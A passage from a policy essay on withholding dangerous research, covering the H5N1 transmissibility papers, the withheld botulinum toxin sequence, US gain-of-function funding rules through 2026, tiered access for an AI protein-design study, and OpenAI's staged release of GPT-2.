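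The NSABB gave the same advice on both papers even though Kawaoka's virus was not highly pathogenic, meaning it did not cause severe disease. Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* describes an interview with *Nature* in which Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, had to explain this.

Both journals were willing to redact the papers if every responsible scientist who requested the missing details for their work could get them. *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" from the government for providing those details, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

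### The pause on experiments

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in both journals that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses already known to spread among ferrets. NIH and other government agencies agreed to observe the pause.

The board had discussed a different kind of moratorium, on communicating such results. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) points out that the researchers' letter did not mention delaying publication. (CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, runs a news service. Its director, Michael Osterholm, was a member of the board and a leading critic of publication.) The letter was mainly about laboratory accidents. In it, the researchers assured the public that trained staff had done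 the experiments in secure facilities, and said governments needed time to find solutions.

The researchers also had a defensive motive. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues feared the government might stop their research, and said it was "a pity that it has come to this". Kawaoka accepted the pause, but within days he argued in a *Nature* commentary, summarised by KFF, that the work was urgent and that abandoning it would be "irresponsible". He thought researchers should find out how the virus might adapt to mammals because it was already circulating in birds.

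### The failed plan for restricted sharing

Fouchier expected the government to present its sharing system by late February. Before it did, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group included both lead researchers, officials from the institute that had funded them, editors from the two journals, Keim, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

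According to the meeting's report, which the National Academies also reprint, a system for sharing the withheld details would have needed someone to decide who qualified for them and an organisation to take responsibility for those decisions. It would also have had to get the details securely to laboratories in many countries and keep them confidential there. The participants could not see how to arrange this quickly under so many national laws. Some also thought redaction would conceal little, because the methods were widely used and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

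The WHO had its own reason to worry about withholding results. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had agreed on a framework for sharing both samples of dangerous influenza viruses and the benefits of research on them. Fouchier's team had worked with a strain from Indonesia and Kawaoka's with one from Vietnam. If American officials decided which Indonesian or Vietnamese scientists could read the results, those countries might reasonably question why they should send more samples.

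Everyone at the Geneva meeting agreed that no sharing system could be ready soon. Most favoured publishing both papers in full instead, after a delay in which officials would explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that neither Keim nor Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that funded the research, supported full publication. The group also extended the pause on experiments without setting an end date.

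Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the choice of participants favoured publication. Many were scientists, and the WHO wanted to protect its agreement on sharing viruses. He thought society should decide how much risk to accept, rather than experts "who have a horse in the race".

Export controls made restricted sharing even harder. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), several of whom had been on the board, report in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* that the board learned redaction was not feasible, partly because export rules required the H5N1 researchers to publish all of their methods and results or none of them. This probably overstates the legal position, since American export rules did not forbid redaction. But the rules might have required licences for sharing the unpublished details with foreign laboratories,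 which would have made a sharing system meant for urgent public health work slow and uncertain.

Kenneth Berns, a virologist on the board, told Holtcamp more bluntly that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

### The March reversal

On 29 and 30 March the board met in private to consider revised versions of both papers. Its members questioned the authors, heard unpublished findings about the virus's evolution in the wild, and received a classified security briefing. When they asked about the sharing system, officials said they were still looking for one.

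The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications. The majority said the board would want to reconsider if Fouchier added information that would let someone build a highly pathogenic virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

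According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority believed that neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both deadly and airborne. They had also become more confident that the details would be useful to health officials, who could look for similar changes in viruses from birds, pigs and people, and use what they found to choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to store. Finally, they feared that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information about a shared threat and become less willing to cooperate.

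The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. They read his data as showing an airborne virus about as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted the benefits. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

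One of Fouchier's clarifications helps explain why the two sides read the same data differently. His virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their noses or windpipes, not when the ferrets caught it through the air. The majority could conclude that the airborne form was not deadly. But the natural virus also killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, and it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The dissenters could therefore answer that a mild infection in ferrets was little evidence that the virus would be mild in people.

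#### Did the new information justify the change?

Before the meeting, people who had followed the case disagreed about whether Fouchier had clarified his original description of the virus's lethality or changed it, according to West Hawaii Today. Few outsiders could judge, because the manuscripts were still confidential. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, told the newspaper he would not be surprised if most or all members saw the work the same way they had in December.

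Osterholm, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's details, complained in a letter after the vote that the board had heard a "one-sided" case designed to produce that result. His main example, CTV News reported, was that speakers had told members the mutations would be valuable for surveillance, but nobody had briefed them on how well surveillance worked or whether it could spot a dangerous virus in time. The dissenters made the same point in the board's findings, so members knew of the weakness. But they still needed evidence about it, especially since the expected benefit to surveillance was one of the majority's main reasons.

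Ehrlich saw a conflict of interest in the board's design. Fauci took part in its debate as a non-voting member, although his institute had paid for the research. She later proposed an independent commission that would limit the role of any agency that had funded the work under review. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board, because members could not correct leaks and mistaken reports without breaking confidentiality.

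The new information probably changed some minds about Fouchier's paper, but it explains much less of the board's unanimous reversal on Kawaoka's. Members already knew in December that his virus was not highly pathogenic, and they recommended redaction anyway. Stronger evidence of benefits may explain part of that reversal. As Berns suggested, much of the rest was probably due to the lack of any system for sharing the details with the right readers, because without one, redaction would have kept them from nearly everyone. The board's findings never give this as a reason to publish, but they call the need for such a system "critical", and even the dissenters agreed that it was needed.

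### How the answers to the four questions changed

In December the board feared that someone might deliberately misuse the research and cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. By March the majority thought misuse unlikely in the near term and had begun to worry that withholding the papers might harm surveillance and international cooperation. The board also used a somewhat different test each time. In December it compared the possible harm with the benefits of publication. In March it started from a strong presumption in favour of publishing, unless there was a significant near-term danger or a risk too great for any benefit to justify. A member who still feared a very unlikely catastrophe could reach different answers under the two tests.

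The December advice did not include an estimate of how soon others could reproduce the work. Two later arguments for publication depended on this. Some participants in Geneva thought experts could easily reconstruct the missing details, so redacting them would achieve little, but the board's majority thought that even the complete papers would not quickly enable harm. These views could both be true if reconstructing the details was easy but turning them into a weapon was hard. If the dissenters were right about the virus, however, easy reconstruction would have been a reason for alarm as well as an argument against secrecy.

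Under the first advice, people with a legitimate need would have had access, but nobody defined who they were. In practice, only the authors, reviewers, editors, officials and invited experts saw the full papers before the reversal. Afterward, anyone could read them, though the majority wanted to keep out hypothetical further data.

The board's first advice also included no condition for ending the restriction. Gregory Breit's committee had promised physicists in 1940 that their papers would eventually appear, but the board never told the influenza researchers when, if ever, they could publish their methods. In practice, the journals' demand for a sharing plan served as the end condition, because they had agreed to redact the papers only if there was such a plan. In November 2012, the NSABB draft report suggested a better condition for future cases, which was that a journal might delay a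 dangerous result until effective countermeasures were widely available.

### The Dutch export licence

NIH director Francis Collins announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's new advice, *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier still had to deal with his own government.

Before the March meeting, the Dutch government had invoked European export-control law and told Erasmus that it needed a licence to publish Fouchier's paper in an American journal. According to Murdock and Koepsell, this delayed publication and complicated redaction, since even sharing the details privately would mean sending them across borders. Fouchier objected that scientists should not need a permit to publish, but applied for one in April. The government granted it within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

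Erasmus challenged the export licence requirement in court to keep it from becoming a precedent. European law exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption covered Fouchier's paper. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, and the case ended without a ruling on whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish this kind of work.

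The Dutch position was stricter than the American one. The Dutch government treated publication abroad as an export, so scientists needed a licence for it, whereas American law generally lets them avoid the licence requirement by publishing everything.

### The end of the pause

The pause on experiments outlasted the dispute over publication by more than half a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with permission from their governments and institutions should go back to work, because some countries had reviewed their safety conditions and others had nearly finished.

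On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over, after a year instead of the planned 60 days. Kawaoka had to wait because the United States was still finishing its rules for funding such experiments. Fouchier planned to resume the part of his work that NIH did not pay for. He told reporters that nobody knew how long the Americans would take.

The researchers who had started the pause also decided when it had achieved its purpose. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called their decision "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). He said that no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that scientists and funders with an interest in the work had dominated the meetings. *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's paper, agreed in an editorial that an independent assessment was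 still missing, but credited the pause with bringing closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits.

Osterholm wanted the experiments to continue and trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do them safely. But he worried about terrorists and about less careful laboratories that could now follow the published methods. He did not believe officials had exhausted the ways of limiting the details to people who needed them.

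## What did biology copy from the H5N1 decision?

After the NSABB's reversal, biologists could cite the H5N1 case as a precedent for either redaction or full publication. Redaction had failed because there was no system for sharing the missing details, but biologists used it again the following year.

### A toxin without its sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a botulinum toxin that scientists at the California Department of Public Health had found through a case of infant botulism. These toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins. Scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970. The California scientists reported an eighth, which existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They left its genetic sequence out of both papers so that nobody could make the toxin before a treatment was available.

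The researchers who found a new botulinum toxin proposed withholding its genetic sequence themselves, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. They consulted several federal agencies, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, said the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever", because the plan was to publish it once an antitoxin existed. The influenza researchers had never received such a promise. The NSABB's draft report of November 2012 had suggested a similar condition for ending the withholding in future cases, and the botulinum researchers may have known of it.

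The case shows most of the signs of copying. It took the same form as the board's first advice and followed it by less than two years. David Relman, a member of the board, compared the two cases in an editorial published with the papers. But the Californians believed they had an untreatable poison and might have withheld the sequence even without the H5N1 dispute. Hooper doubted that the case set a strong precedent and wanted editors to decide each case separately. Neither he nor Relman knew of earlier cases in which biologists had voluntarily withheld results for security reasons. The nearest parallel CIDRAP offered was cryptography in the 1980s.

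Six current and former members of the NSABB were more enthusiastic. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, an *mBio* editorial, they said the papers set a precedent because the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had done what the board originally wanted for H5N1. The six still wanted to know who counted as a responsible scientist, who would get the sequence, and how to preserve it for later generations. They also knew of no formal review under export law.

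The same editorial mentions at least two other papers on laboratory-made changes to bird flu viruses that journals had published in full since 2012. In both cases, the editors wrote a separate piece explaining why. Editors do not normally explain a decision to publish a whole paper, so this suggests that a norm was forming. Journals still usually published this kind of research in full, but editors now felt they had to defend doing so.

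Ron Fouchier, one of the H5N1 researchers, asked why the Californians had not waited for an antitoxin. "Why rush now?" he said in Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*. Hooper replied that the journal thought other scientists should know about the toxin promptly. Redaction let the journal warn them without waiting for an antitoxin.

#### Who approved the decision

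The journal's editors had written that the authors consulted government agencies and "received approval to publish both manuscripts" without the sequences. The following spring, Korch (2014) denied this on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, writing that officials had spoken with one of the authors but had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or refuse publication, and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

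With the correction, the precedent is a private choice by a few authors and editors, and the next group to face such a choice could decide differently. Had the government approved the procedure, other journals might have felt obliged to follow it.

#### How the secrecy ended

In June 2015, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the new toxin. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military product that might have been less potent, though she called this a guess. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, had already published the sequence in December 2014.

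The secrecy therefore lasted 14 months and ended because the reason for it had gone, which is the opposite of drift. It was an awkward success, though, because the lack of a treatment had justified the secrecy, and one was apparently already available.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, praised the authors for acting responsibly but thought they had withheld too much. Vetted laboratories could obtain the bacterium under federal rules for dangerous agents. Keim believed they could have received it sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have been given the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. If he was right, withholding the sequence may have delayed the research that showed the secrecy was unnecessary. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a sunset clause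 could require its release.

### From publication to funding

By the time a journal receives a dangerous result, the experiment is over and several people already know how to repeat it. A funding agency can intervene before the experiment begins, and from 2012 the US government put most of its effort into intervening at that earlier stage.

At the end of March 2012, as the NSABB was reversing its advice, the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). It applied to federally funded work that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and that officials could reasonably expect to have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit. If such a project also met the definition of DURC, the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could refuse funding if the plan was not good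 enough.

In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Gerald Epstein of the RAND Corporation finds that this policy would have covered both H5N1 projects. He also finds it too shallow, because it held an experiment that might start a pandemic to the same standard as one with much smaller risks.

The H5N1 controversy gave officials a reason to adopt an existing scheme, so it explains the policy's timing better than its design. The NSABB had proposed such a review in 2007 and had waited more than four years for an official response. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes a 2003 National Academies report that listed seven similar "experiments of concern" for review before they started.

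#### The 2013 framework

The health department's February 2013 framework was shaped more by H5N1. It covered proposals to make H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. In August the department extended it to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun killing people in China. A panel above the funding agency had to approve each project, which reduced the conflict of interest of an agency judging work it wants to fund.

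A project also had to meet seven criteria. One was that officials expected the researchers to share their results broadly, so the department was not supposed to fund an experiment whose results it would later want to hide. Full publication, which the board chose in its second decision in 2012 after the experiments were finished, had become a condition of funding new ones.

#### Accidents replace misuse

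In 2014 the government's laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild influenza culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that anyone had deliberately made more dangerous, but they changed the argument because they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories in the country could lose control of a pathogen.

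A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail work on potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed its risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

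In 2011 the NSABB worried mainly that someone would misuse a published method. The later funding pause was a response to accidents, which can happen whether or not anyone publishes. Because the form of restriction had also changed, from editing papers to withholding grants, the pause was a new policy rather than a case of drift.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy after broad consultation. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department adopted a framework based on it and lifted the pause for its own research. No other department did the same, so the pause stayed in force for the others. The new rules applied to any pathogen that researchers had enhanced until it was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and no longer named particular viruses.

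### The rule against unlikely pathogens

The 2013 framework also required that the proposed virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important criterion. Scientists justify making a dangerous pathogen by saying the knowledge will help people prepare for it. If the pathogen is very unlikely to evolve naturally, there is little to prepare for, and it could cause a pandemic mainly by escaping from the laboratory or being stolen.

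The White House loosened the wording in 2017 because a future pandemic might come from a pathogen that had not evolved naturally. The threat still had to be credible, so researchers could not justify their work by speculation alone.

In May 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic had revived the dispute over such research, the government merged its dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy. The new policy was stricter in several ways. It covered moderately virulent pathogens as well as highly virulent ones, and it ended an exemption for vaccine development and surveillance. It also made the criteria clearly mandatory, whereas the health department's 2017 framework had only told reviewers to consider them. But it omitted the "No Blue Sky" principle, while keeping the other criteria almost word for word.

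Epstein found the omission hard to explain. Even with it, a project's benefits still had to justify its risks, and research on an implausible pathogen should fail that test. But he argues that researchers could now claim that basic knowledge might someday help against some other pandemic. Nobody can measure that benefit, so it could excuse almost any risk.

This fits the definition of drift. Officials kept the review and nearly all its wording but dropped the criterion that best explained why anyone should take the risk. Epstein's logic is persuasive, but nobody learned what the change would do in practice. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and that month President Trump issued an executive order telling officials to replace it.

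### The ban of 2026

The order suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects were paused. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

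The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. A project that might fall under the ban can go ahead if an independent review body concludes that it does not. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

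The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Those effects marked a project for closer examination, and the official view was that nobody should regard the DURC label "pejoratively", but in 2026 the same kinds of outcome can disqualify a project from federal funding. The list of 15 agents has gone, so the ban can apply to any pathogen. One of the outcomes is recreating an extinct agent, so federal agencies could no longer pay for work like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which the NSABB had wanted published openly in 2005.

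A footnote softens the ban by requiring officials to weigh the value of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. But without the "No Blue Sky" principle, they have no stated way to separate plausible threats from imaginary ones. This vagueness troubles even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight. Huxiu reports that he thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

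Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH issued its requirements.

The government has changed its rules on publication much less than its rules on funding:

| Policy | Must the pathogen be a plausible threat outside the laboratory? | What should happen to the results? |
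|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | Yes, it must be one that natural evolution could produce | Researchers share them broadly |
| 2017 guidance | Yes, it must be a "credible source" of a future pandemic | Researchers communicate them "responsibly" |
| 2024 policy | No such rule | Researchers communicate them "responsibly" |
| 2026 policy | No such rule | Funders may set conditions on sharing, and journals are asked to consider stricter review |

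The 2017 guidance replaced "broadly" with "responsibly", which reopened the possibility of withholding results, because officials recognised that sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely. Neither that guidance nor its successors set up the system for limited sharing that the NSABB had called critical in 2012. Authors and editors still decide what to publish.

### How often reviewers found anything

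Editors had been looking for dangerous papers since well before H5N1. In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. Rappert collected the results, along with figures from research funders:

| Reviewer | Submissions | Flagged for security | Refused for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
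| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 grant proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 grant proposals | 0 (both failed on scientific merit) |

At the Nature group, that is about one manuscript in 2,600. These numbers were low even though a multibillion-dollar expansion of American biodefence research should have been producing more worrying results than usual.

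Rappert thinks the reviews were designed in a way that would seldom find any danger, so he does not conclude that the danger was small. Editors judge one paper at a time, and one paper rarely adds much to what other scientists have already published, so its authors can nearly always say that the dangerous step came earlier. A reviewer who looked at a whole line of research might reach a different conclusion. The reviewers also had no agreed method for estimating the chance that an unknown person would misuse a result at some unknown time. They usually took the benefits of research for granted, while anyone who saw a risk had to prove it.

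A 2007 survey of American scientists supports part of his argument. Nearly one in six respondents said worries about bioterrorism had changed their research, including what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated it. Only 16 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that some scientists withheld work before any editor saw a manuscript. If so, the journals' figures understate how often scientists saw a danger, though they are little help in judging whether those scientists were right.

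The same puzzle appeared when the government began reviewing proposals. Under the health department's 2017 framework, officials reviewed four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research never reached the reviewers.

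Rappert also criticises how little the field learned from its own reviews. Resnik and colleagues had urged more biomedical journals to adopt security policies without asking what existing policies had achieved. A norm can drift when journals screen every paper for years and nobody checks whether the screening works.

### Tiered access to protein designs

Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the 2026 ban, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. One such project produced biology's first working version of the sharing system that failed to appear in 2012.

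Companies that make DNA to order check requests against known dangerous sequences. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted to know whether toxic proteins redesigned by artificial intelligence would get past those checks. According to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, the team generated thousands of variants of known toxins and tested them against the screening software, which missed some. *The Paraphrase Project*, on Horvitz's website, explains that the team then worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to improve the software. This followed the custom in computer security of repairing a weakness before describing it in public.

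*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to keep bad actors from reproducing the designs. He gave an endowment to a non-profit group, which would set up different levels of access and decide how much to share with each person. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, the first time the journal had used tiered access.

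In 2012 *Science* also insisted on a way for qualified researchers to get the missing details, but no government agency would provide one. In 2025 an author found an organisation to provide access and paid for it himself, so publication did not have to wait for a government.

The protein data was also easier to share with those who needed it. The H5N1 details had to reach laboratories in many countries quickly, whereas the protein data mattered most to companies that screen DNA orders. Four of those companies had helped with the study, so they could fix their software before anyone outside the project applied for access. Export law could still complicate private sharing, as it did in 2012.

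There is little evidence that Horvitz copied the NSABB's plan. The Tech traces the idea of an endowment to his earlier work on AI at Stanford. The arrangement looks more like Keim's 2015 suggestion that a third party hold sensitive data, although Horvitz may have come up with the idea independently.

The harm also seems to have been less immediate than the first results implied. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that the design tools could not yet reliably alter a protein so that it both kept working and escaped the screening. Making and testing the designs also took considerable time, money and skill. These tools are improving quickly, so whoever controls the data will need to reassess the risk.

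Keim had wanted the third party to have no conflict of interest. A group endowed by the study's leader only partly meets that standard, even if it makes every access decision independently.

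## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages, and what did the delay show?

In early 2019, AI researchers had nothing like the biologists' advisory board or funding reviews. They usually published their methods in full, and many also shared their trained models. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, broke with that custom on 14 February, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it.

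GPT-2 is a language model, which means it assigns probabilities to sequences of words. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word from the words before it. When a user types an opening, the model continues it by adding one likely word after another. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model.

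According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to a limited extent, without training for those tasks. But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text.

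### "Too dangerous to release"

In its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for its release decision. It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Many people remember OpenAI as having said that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", but the phrase does not appear in the announcement. The headline of The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) also attributes that view to the company.

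The popular account is that OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it was too dangerous to release. This gets the motive right but makes OpenAI sound much more certain than it was. The difference matters when judging the decision in hindsight, because finding that GPT-2 was harmless would refute the claim that it was too dangerous, but not the claim that nobody yet knew whether it was.

### Lessons from security and biology

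In a 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues had already urged AI researchers to borrow practices from fields with more experience of dual-use work, especially computer security. They asked whether AI researchers should delay or withhold some findings, as security researchers do, and praised biologists' debate over gain-of-function research as a model of healthy discussion.

Besides risk assessment before publication and central access, the report by Brundage and colleagues suggested that trusted organisations share sensitive results only among themselves. It also suggested that an institution could hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while its authors kept the credit. Physicists had received much the same offer in 1939. The report drew mainly a warning from cryptography. AI systems, like ciphers, are algorithms that run on ordinary computers, so governments might impose export controls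 again, which Brundage and colleagues thought "may well be a path we should avoid".

The report clearly influenced the release of GPT-2. Three of its authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were among the seven people who signed OpenAI's announcement. They cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication, and described the release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for fixing a flaw before publicising it.

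The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the analogy to responsible disclosure was badly mistaken. Responsible disclosure involves a vendor who can repair the flaw and an expectation that the details will become public within a reasonable time. No vendor could repair the public's readiness to believe false news, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. EFF also argued that waiting would only increase the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while everyone else remained ignorant of it.

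Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, found more merit in the comparison. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to prepare for. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, did not want AI researchers to surprise the public in the same way. He thought people rarely take a warning seriously until they see the technology working.

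Both had a point. The delay was somewhat useful because it let people partly prepare for GPT-2, by learning to distrust online text or by building detectors. But nobody could say when the public would be ready for machine-written text, whereas it is clear when a software patch is ready.

OpenAI adapted a general idea from these fields. Redaction would have kept the H5N1 methods out of print, whereas OpenAI published its methods, at least in outline, and withheld the working system.

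### The four releases

OpenAI's February announcement included no plan to release GPT-2 in stages, only a promise to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. In May, OpenAI adopted both staged release and private sharing of the larger versions with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
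| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months and a model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A detector and a summary of the model's known problems |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

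Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could produce coherent text with each model size, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, what misuse it had seen, and how soon others might publish something similar. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the first one released but much less risky than the full model. It also believed many groups could already train a model of that quality. The decision therefore depended partly on what other people could do.

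A staged release also requires the developer to keep the later stages secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by letting people use it online before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Studies between the releases

Four research groups outside OpenAI studied the full model before its release. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well people could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model, which had been trained further on specialised material.

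#### Credibility

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI noted that a person had chosen some of the samples, to imitate a disinformation operation in which staff pick the best output. The result therefore measures what a person and the model can do together, and is weaker evidence for the fear that the model could produce convincing propaganda by itself in huge quantities.

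Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model.

In November, OpenAI compared the full model only with the 774-million version, which was reasonable because that version was already public. But the difference between the 355-million version and the full one was 0.84 points, more than four times the difference OpenAI weighed. A staged release can therefore have the same weakness that Rappert found in journals' reviews of single papers.

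#### Detection

In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The required accuracy is so high because people write most of the text online. Suppose machines write one post in a hundred, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. About five in six of its alarms would be false. With 99.9 percent accuracy on both kinds of post, about one in eleven would be false.

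By November OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. OpenAI did not consider the detector good enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It published the detector for other researchers, although doing so would also help people who wanted to evade detection.

The same work provided an argument against withholding the model. Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training detectors on that text made them more accurate and robust. OpenAI had published samples from the full model in May, which helped outside researchers, but without the model they could not generate new text or test the effects of fine-tuning.

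#### Misuse

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each. This established that extremists could misuse the model, though not that any had.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or incidents. In November it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By August it had already seen several beneficial uses, including tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

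### Copies and rival models

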